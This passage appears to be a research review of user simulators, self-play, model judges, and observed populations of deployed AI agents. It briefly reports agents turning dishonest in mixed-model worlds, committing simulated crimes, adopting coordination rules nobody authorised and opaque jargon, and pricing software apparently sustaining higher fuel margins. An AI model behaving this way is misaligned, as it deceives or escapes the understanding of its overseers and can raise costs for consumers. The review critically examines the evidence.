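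Larger fine-tuned simulators produced better assistants. Assistants trained with simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights won 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of comparisons with the untrained assistant. The larger simulators also predicted real users' messages better, but most of that improvement came between 7 and 14 billion weights, while almost all of the assistants' improvement came between 14 and 32 billion. How accurately a simulator predicts users' messages is therefore only a rough guide to how well it trains an assistant.

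The choice of simulator mattered most in open-ended tasks. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met more of the requirements than the one trained with the plain role-player, by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-play and 10.2 in editing. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics and coding. Success in those tasks depends mainly on whether the assistant can solve the problem, which it could not learn from any of the simulators.

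### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured these differences in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. The user has a task, such as changing a flight, and the agent can look up and change records but must follow the company's rules. At the end, a program checks whether the records are correct.

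A language model normally plays the customer. In one study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

GPT-4o's behaviour as a customer shows why a simulated user can be easier to serve.

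| Feature of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People often began with little more than a general request, so the agent had to ask for their details. Simulators tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers right away. When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain than simulators, which politely suggested something else.

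To summarise such differences, Zhou and colleagues score each feature with

100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one. For politeness, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 48. They combine these scores with two others, for how well the simulator reproduces the agent's success rate and people's ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The formula compares only averages for behaviour, so it can't tell a mixture of polite and rude customers from a simulator that is always moderately polite.

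Fine-tuning a simulator on human messages doesn't guarantee realism either. The study included four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human behaviour, and the agent did worse with all of them than with people. One of them, UserLM-8B, was trained on WildChat much like Suh and colleagues' simulator. It gave almost twice as many names and numbers per message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues think these models had trouble following the detailed instructions. A simulator trained on open-ended chats may work well for training agents on writing tasks but poorly for simulating airline customers.

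The figures from tests with people also have limits. The participants were playing customers with assigned problems, so they had less at stake than someone trying to fix their own flight booking. Nearly all of them came from one mostly English-speaking population.

### Searching for more realistic role-players

One possible remedy is to tell the simulator how people behave. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to the human figures, but others moved further away, which lowered the overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

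*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) replaces handwritten instructions with an automatic search. A language model repeatedly revises a program that writes characters for the simulated user to play, including instructions such as answering only one question at a time. The search keeps programs that produce conversations a classifier labels as human and characters that cover the range of behaviour seen in real conversations. For customer service, the human examples came from the study by Zhou and colleagues.

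People who read the resulting conversations judged the simulated user to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulator.

The researchers then trained two copies of a Gemma model with 31 billion weights to imitate successful customer service conversations. One copy learned only from conversations with the standard simulator, and the other from a mixture that included the new characters. In 239 chats with 36 people, the agent trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of tasks and the other agent 29.5%, a difference of about 7 percentage points, or 23% in relative terms. If each agent took part in about half of the chats, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Unwanted actions fell from 18.6% to 10.2%, and the evidence for that difference is somewhat stronger.

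The result is consistent with that of Suh and colleagues, in a different kind of task and with a much larger model. However, the test with people didn't include the agent as it was before training, so it doesn't show whether training with the standard simulator helped or did harm. A language model also suggested what the participants might do next, so they weren't acting entirely freely.

### A role-playing simulator that did help

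An earlier project had more success with an ordinary role-player. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to think beyond its next reply. For each possible reply, GPT-4o-mini played the user and the conversation continued for a few more turns. The reply's value was the average score of these simulated futures, where the score of a conversation t with goal g is

R(t, g) = S(t, g) − min(λ · length, 1) + J(t).

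S measures success at the task, for example by running the finished code or comparing a document with the real article that served as the user's goal. The second term penalises long conversations. J is a language model's rating of how well the assistant engaged the user. A question such as "Which tone would you like?" adds nothing to the document at first, but it can receive a high value if it leads to a better document later.

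The researchers tested the trained assistant with 201 people, who wrote the same three kinds of text as in the later study by Suh and colleagues. Each person worked with one assistant for at least eight turns and then rated it. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant than with the original model, and people finished 10.4% sooner. They finished 15.6% sooner than with a version prompted to ask questions. Some participants complained that the prompted version kept repeating questions, so the trained one had apparently learned something about when to ask.

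Wu and colleagues took a version of the model trained only on coding tasks and tested it on questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The habit of asking carried over to the new task better than the judgement about when asking was necessary.

These results seem to conflict with those of Suh and colleagues, who adapted their role-player's instructions from CollabLLM. One difference is that Suh and colleagues based the reward entirely on judges' ratings of helpfulness, while CollabLLM also rewarded a correct or accurate result and penalised length. An assistant can't raise those parts of its score just by writing in a style that a judge likes.

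The tests with people also measured different things. In CollabLLM, people rated a whole conversation with one assistant. In the later study, they chose between two replies at every turn, and both assistants had to continue from the chosen reply. An assistant that asks a useful question may lose to one that immediately provides a draft, and then it never gets to use the answer. Choosing at every turn might therefore hide some benefits of training, though the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still won.

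### What negotiators learned from self-play

Self-play can also produce large gains with people. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used Lewis and colleagues' negotiation game over books, hats and balls. After talking, the players submit separate proposals, and both score zero if these don't match. The researchers changed the players' interests with one number, λ:

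R₁ = X + λY,

where X is the value of the items player 1 receives and Y is the value of the other player's items to that player. With λ = 0, each player cares only about its own items. With λ = 1, they share a score, and with λ = −1, one player's gain is the other's loss.

GPT-3.5 played 500 games with a copy of itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the conversations that scored above average. They repeated this up to ten times. They then had it play a total of 1,175 games with people from a pool of 60 online workers.

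| Players' interests | Partner | Average score before and after training | Games ending in a deal before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own items only | Copy of itself | 0.4 → 5.8 | 6.8% → 96.4% |
| Own items only | People | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13.3% → 76.5% |
| Shared score | Copy of itself | 0.7 → 12.1 | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Shared score | People | 4.6 → 11.6 | 32.7% → 64.0% |

The scores rose 14 to 17 times in self-play and 2.5 to 6 times with people. But when players cared only about their own items, nearly all the gain with people came from more games ending in a deal. Dividing the average score by the share of games that ended in a deal gives about 6 points per deal before training and 6.4 after it. The deals weren't more efficient either. In about two thirds of them, before and after training, neither player could have gained without the other losing. Liao and colleagues reach the same conclusion.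 Among games with people that ended in a deal, they found no tendency for scores to rise during training.

Learning the required format explains only part of this. Before training, more than 90% of self-play games ended without a deal, both when players shared a score and when they cared about their own items. The program stopped a game after five invalid messages in a row, which ended 22% of the games with a shared score and only 1% of the others. More often, GPT-3.5 invented items, misstated their value or submitted a proposal that contradicted what it had just agreed to. The share of messages with such errors fell from 27% to 6% in one version of the game and from 24% to 4% in the other.

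This helps explain why the gains carried over to people. Remembering what is being negotiated and submitting the agreed proposal works with any partner who speaks English, because it doesn't depend on a convention that only copies of the model share. These skills are part of social competence, but a basic part, and there is little sign that the model became better at bargaining.

A more capable model would have had less to gain from this training. Without training, GPT-4 already averaged 4.3 in self-play when players cared only about their own items, compared with 0.4 for GPT-3.5. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than either, so similar training probably wouldn't multiply their scores. After fine-tuning on only 300 games between people, GPT-3.5 averaged 4.8 with people, about as much as self-play alone had achieved. Two rounds of self-play then raised this to 5.7.

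With λ = −1, the model got better at reaching deals with its copy but not at playing against GPT-4, and early tests suggested that it would often fail to reach deals with people. Self-play's guarantee for two-player zero-sum games doesn't rule out such failures. The guarantee is at most that an agent won't lose on average, and in this version a player can ensure that by never agreeing to anything.

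### Judges that overrate the models they help train

In those negotiations, the rules of the game determined the reward. In role-play, a language model usually judges how well each character did. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the same judge helps train a model and then grades it.

They first trained Mistral-7B to imitate conversations between copies of GPT-4. They then had it play both characters and trained it on its best conversations. In both stages, GPT-4 selected the conversations by rating how well the characters achieved their goals. Finally, GPT-4 and people rated the same 28 conversations per model on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-3.5 played the other character in these conversations.

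| Model playing the character | GPT-4's rating | People's rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| After imitating GPT-4 | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| After imitation and training on its own best conversations | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

The trained model improved by 2.46 points when GPT-4 rated it, almost catching up with GPT-4. When people rated it, the improvement was 1.40 points, which closed only about 60% of the original gap.

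Most of the overrating appeared after the imitation stage. The model may have learned GPT-4's manner of speaking, which GPT-4 then rated highly, without learning as much of its skill. Training the model on its own best conversations increased the overrating only slightly.

The sample is small, and even the improvement people saw narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). People also read finished conversations instead of taking part in them, so Wang and colleagues measured whether the judge agreed with human readers, not whether the model had become a better partner for people.

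Later work confirms that model judges can be too generous, though not always in this way. In the customer service study, Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's ratings with those of the people who had talked to the agent. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall quality, but slightly lower for task completion. The agent hadn't trained on these ratings, so a judge can be too generous even to a model that wasn't trained to score well with it.

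A high correlation with human ratings, like the one in the SocialRL project on role-play scenes, shows that the judge ranks conversations much as people do. That is enough for some purposes but not for measuring how good a model is, because the correlation would be the same if the judge added two points to every score.

Using different judges for training and testing reduces the risk. Suh and colleagues did this on WildBench, where three models from other developers graded the replies. The assistant trained with the role-player still won 55.4% of comparisons, a much smaller advantage than one would expect from its training rewards.

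Rule-based checks don't always match users' judgments either. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged 70.6% of the customer service conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Users may be wrong in some of these cases, since a customer can't see whether the agent changed the wrong record. But an agent trained only to pass the check wouldn't be rewarded for explaining a refusal clearly or sparing the customer effort.

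### Why some gains carry over to people

Suh and colleagues used the same judges with the fine-tuned simulator, so the judges' ratings alone can't explain why the role-player failed. More likely, the two weaknesses reinforce each other. A cooperative simulated user accepts a polished but generic draft, and the judges then rate the conversation highly. A more realistic user is more likely to object or change the request, so the same draft leads to a worse conversation and a lower reward. Rewarding the finished work, as CollabLLM does, could partly correct this even with an unrealistic user.

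Human data can enter training in other places. For writing tasks, the goals of CollabLLM's simulated users came from articles that people had written. The negotiators had no human examples of the game in the main experiment, but they began with a language model's knowledge of English and bargaining. Lewis and colleagues trained small networks on a few thousand conversations, and these networks scored lower with people after reinforcement learning. Liao and colleagues suggest that better language models may resist the harmful effects of self-play, and that ten rounds may have been too few for those effects to appear.

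The starting level matters because a weak model can improve in ways that help every partner. GPT-3.5 rarely finished a game before training, so almost any partner would have noticed the improvement. The untrained assistant in Suh and colleagues' study could already write an acceptable blog post, so further improvement depended on judging what a particular person wanted, which is hard to practice with an unrealistic partner. If this is right, realistic partners should become more important as models improve, except in tasks such as mathematics where the answer doesn't depend on the user.

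None of the published comparisons here varies both the reward and the simulator. Researchers could train four versions of the same assistant, pairing either a role-player or a fine-tuned simulator with either CollabLLM's reward or judges' ratings alone. People's ratings of whole conversations with each version would then show whether a better reward can make up for an unrealistic partner.

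## Observation of long-running and deployed agent populations

A test game of Overcooked lasts a minute or two, and most test negotiations between agents end after a few messages. Some agents now work alongside each other for weeks, or set prices that real customers pay. Observing them shows what happens over long periods, among different models and with real consequences. But researchers usually see only one history of each group and have no matching group for comparison, so they can rarely be sure what caused a change.

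Observers also need to know why an agent's behavior changed. Training may have altered its weights, or its memory may now contain different text. The agent may also have learned nothing and only received new instructions from its owner.

### Expressions that spread through simulated towns

Emergence, a New York company that develops AI agents, runs simulated towns in which agents hold jobs, spend a currency and vote on changes to a constitution. The agents have more than 120 tools, including web browsing, and receive real news and New York weather. In September 2026 the company published a second study of these towns. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) reports that the study ran 80 agents in eight separate towns for 16 days. In seven towns all ten agents used the same model, and the eighth mixed models. The towns also had a central bank and reputation scores.

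The agents wrote in clear English at first. Within days they were coining expressions and giving familiar words new meanings, though nobody had asked them to or rewarded them for it. Human reviewers couldn't follow many of the messages. The table shows the approximate share of messages they found unreadable in the first days, with one expression from each model's agents.

| Model | Unreadable messages | Expression | Meaning |
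|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55% | "kintsugi" (Japanese pottery repair with visible seams) | The resilience of a system |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | "clean null" | A confirmed absence of any signal, which counts as evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Over 40% | "name-first" | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting your name to it |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20% | "forge-smith" | An agent that builds tools for others |
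| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Few | "the ledger remembers" | Others will judge you by your past actions |

Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) reports that the Mistral agents' phrase appeared more than 5,000 times. If all of these uses came from the ten agents in the Mistral world, each agent used it about 31 times a day on average. Their messages still stayed mostly readable, so a convention can spread through a group without making its conversations hard to follow.

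Andrea Baronchelli's September 2026 essay *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, which reuses the title of the 2006 naming-game paper, describes how the terms spread. One agent introduced an expression, and others adopted it and soon used it without explanation. Some expressions became patterns for making new ones. This resembles the naming game, except that agents could say anything and received no reward for matching each other's terms.

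The agents ran on finished commercial models, so the new vocabulary was in their memories and the town's records, not in their weights. An agent that reads a phrase in its notes every day is likely to use it again, so a few agents could have produced most of the 5,000 uses. The count therefore doesn't show how widely the phrase spread.

Some of the odd wording may not have come from the group. Sullivan and Koller trace a similarly dense style in Claude models to training. Ten copies of a model that writes this way would seem to share a dialect even if none had picked it up from the others. The agents' language became less clear the more they interacted, which suggests that the group mattered. But an agent working alone on an increasingly complicated project might also become harder to follow. Placing a single agent in an otherwise identical town would help show how much the group contributed.

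### How linguists read the messages

The Guardian showed some of the expressions to Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang and new language at King's College London. Thorne compared them to *Finnegans Wake* and the novels of Flann O'Brien, and called them a mixture of poetic language, technical language and ordinary metaphor. According to ИноСМИ's *Эксперты бьют тревогу* (2026), a Russian translation of the Guardian's article, Thorne thought they had the same effect as slang and business jargon, which bind a group together and shut out everyone else. Niall Curry, a linguist at the University of Birmingham, suggested instead that agents may simplify their language to reduce computing costs.

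Saving effort explains a term such as "clean null", but not the most widely quoted example, in which a Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" meant independent reviewers. The phrase has 13 words, four more than the plain version, "three independent reviewers each made the paper more accurate". Messages did become much shorter in GlossoGen's medical task, but the towns put less pressure on agents to be brief.

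Thorne's explanation fits the example better, but it describes what slang does among people, who care about belonging to a group. The messages alone can't show whether anything comparable influenced the agents. The agents may have just continued in the style of the text already in their context.

SmarterArticles argues that the messages are compressed English whose parts a reader can recover. That works for the paper and its reviewers, but less well for a DeepSeek agent's remark that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Demurrage is a charge on idle wealth, but knowing this doesn't make the rest clear. Baronchelli distinguishes compressed messages and shared metaphors from technical jargon that doesn't clearly refer to anything. People may be unable to understand such jargon because it has no meaning, even to another agent. A fluent reply in the same style wouldn't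 prove that the receiving agent understood the message, so researchers would have to check whether it then did what the sender wanted.

Outsiders couldn't yet make such checks when the study appeared. Emergence had published its configuration files and interactive replays of each world, but not the full transcripts.

### What a single run leaves open

Baronchelli is cautious about the study for two reasons. Emergence ran each world only once, so the results show that shared expressions can arise but not how reliably they do. The study also does not show that the agents invented an entirely new language or deliberately hid their conversations, as some headlines implied.

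The company's earlier study is a reason to take the first point seriously. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) followed five worlds of ten agents for 15 days. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reported that the Claude agents were the safest, while the Grok agents committed 180 crimes and died out within four days. But according to the project's own page, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company had run each configuration several times and published one representative run, and the numbers varied between runs. In the second study, 55% of messages were unreadable for Gemini and 20% for DeepSeek, and nobody can tell how much of that difference would remain if Emergence ran both worlds again. Thousands of messages from one world don't solve this problem, because the agents were reading and copying each other.

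The same applies to the emergencies that Emergence staged in the second study. RT en Español's *Agentes de IA crean dialectos extraños para comunicarse* (2026) reproduces the company's announcement, which lists a phishing attack, a misinformation campaign and a breach of the agents' memories. Each model had only one world to itself, so there was no copy without the emergencies to show what its agents would have done otherwise.

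### Groups of mixed models

In the first study, some models behaved differently in the mixed world than they did with copies of themselves. Claude agents stayed honest in their own world but were not consistently honest alongside other models. Shaastra, a magazine published by the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, attributes this to the influence of their peers. The mixed world also had the most disagreement and the most substantive debate. A developer who had tested Claude agents only with each other would have missed the change in their honesty. Prasenjit Dey, who heads Emergence in India, points out that one company's agents may come from several suppliers, some of which test their products less thoroughly than others.

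In a comment on a Northeastern University news article, *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, Downes (2026) notes that agents in the second study used less slang and jargon when different models took part. They still used some in the mixed world, where "cold read", meaning a check by someone with no stake in the result, appeared 1,472 times, or about nine times a day for each agent.

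The difference may arise because copies of a model tend to favour the same phrases, or because agents based on different models have to explain themselves more often. Either explanation would fit Saab and Abdallah's finding that some mixed groups stayed divided. But there was only one mixed world, and it may have produced less slang by chance.

The AI Village provides a longer record, with agents from different companies pursuing shared goals for more than a year. Each agent has its own virtual computer and memory files, and they communicate by group chat, email and shared documents. The project began with four agents and grew to 27. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer and, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, treats it as closer to a field site than a controlled experiment. If the agents cooperate better than they did a year ago, newer models,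 longer memories or different goals could each explain it.

Agents can store memory outside themselves, where other agents can use it. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents compete for limited resources and have limited lifespans, but the documents and other objects they make outlast them and influence later agents. A group can therefore keep a way of working even after all its original members have been replaced. A newcomer can follow it by reading the instructions, but may be no better at dealing with a group that left none.

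Agents that coordinate better don't necessarily do what people want. Baronchelli notes that during a 2026 evaluation, agents developed shared rules for coordinating work that nobody had authorised.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence predates language-model agents. It comes from German petrol stations, which by mid-2017 could easily buy software that set their prices automatically. Simulated pricing algorithms had learned to keep prices high, and economists wanted to know whether real ones did the same. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied stations' margins, meaning the difference between the pump price and the wholesale cost of fuel. They had detailed records because German stations must report every price change to the authorities.

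The records don't show which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it. They looked for abrupt changes in how often a station adjusted its prices, how large the adjustments were and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as having adopted the software if several of these changed at around the same time.

They then compared stations according to what their rivals had done:

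- **No nearby competitor.** Margins didn't rise after adoption.
- **At least one competitor.** The margins of stations that adopted the software rose by 9% on average.
- **Two stations, one of which adopted.** Margins in the local market didn't change.
- **Two stations that both adopted.** Margins in the local market rose by 28%.

This comparison helps rule out the simplest explanation, that the software just predicted demand better. Better predictions should also have helped a station with no competitor, or one whose rival still set prices by hand. But the increase, which drivers paid for, appeared only when competing stations both used software to set prices.

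A station might still have bought the software because its local market was already changing. Assad and colleagues therefore used decisions made at each petrol brand's headquarters. If a brand adopts the software widely, each of its stations is more likely to have it, regardless of local conditions. This method separates adoption from those conditions, but not from anything else the brand changed at the same time.

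The timing also suggests that the programs may have gradually learned how their rivals responded. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs. If the programs had come with a fixed rule for keeping prices high, the rise should have started sooner. But the delay could also mean that managers took a year to find the most profitable settings, in which case the managers learned rather than the programs.

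The programs can't have learned as slowly as Calvano and colleagues' simulated firms, which needed about 850,000 periods. A station that reconsidered its price every ten minutes would make only about 53,000 decisions in a year. The software must have started with more knowledge, learned more efficiently or followed rules that people adjusted. Price records can't show which of these happened, so nobody outside the suppliers can say whether anything like weights changed.

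Inferring adoption can also bias the estimate. If the researchers misclassified stations at random, the true effect is probably larger than their estimate, because the groups they compared were partly mixed together. A systematic error would be more serious. For example, two neighbouring stations might begin to watch each other more closely for a reason other than adoption, such as a new manager at one of them. Both might then respond faster and change prices more often, so they would look like adopters, and the closer attention could itself have changed their margins.

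The records also don't show whether two neighbouring stations used the same program. If they did, the result resembles self-play, and Eschenbaum and colleagues' simulated algorithms lost their high profits when they faced unfamiliar rivals. The German data link programs to higher margins in a real market, but they don't show that a program trained against one rival could also achieve higher margins against another.

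### Moltbook: whose behaviour is it?

On Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, AI agents write the posts and comments while people mostly watch. Each agent has a human owner, who gives it a character and can tell it what to post. Posts in which agents seemed to found religions or plot against humanity attracted wide attention. These posts are evidence about agents' social behaviour only if the agents, rather than their owners, came up with them.

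Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to distinguish those that agents made on their own from those their owners prompted. Agents acting on their own check Moltbook on a regular schedule, so the intervals between their posts are fairly even. Prompts from an owner disrupt that rhythm. None of the widely shared episodes that Li traced began with a clearly independent agent, although some of the accounts had posted too little to classify.

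Regular timing shows only that the owner probably didn't prompt a particular post. An owner can tell an agent once to behave like a prophet, then leave it running for weeks, and its religious posts will still appear on schedule.
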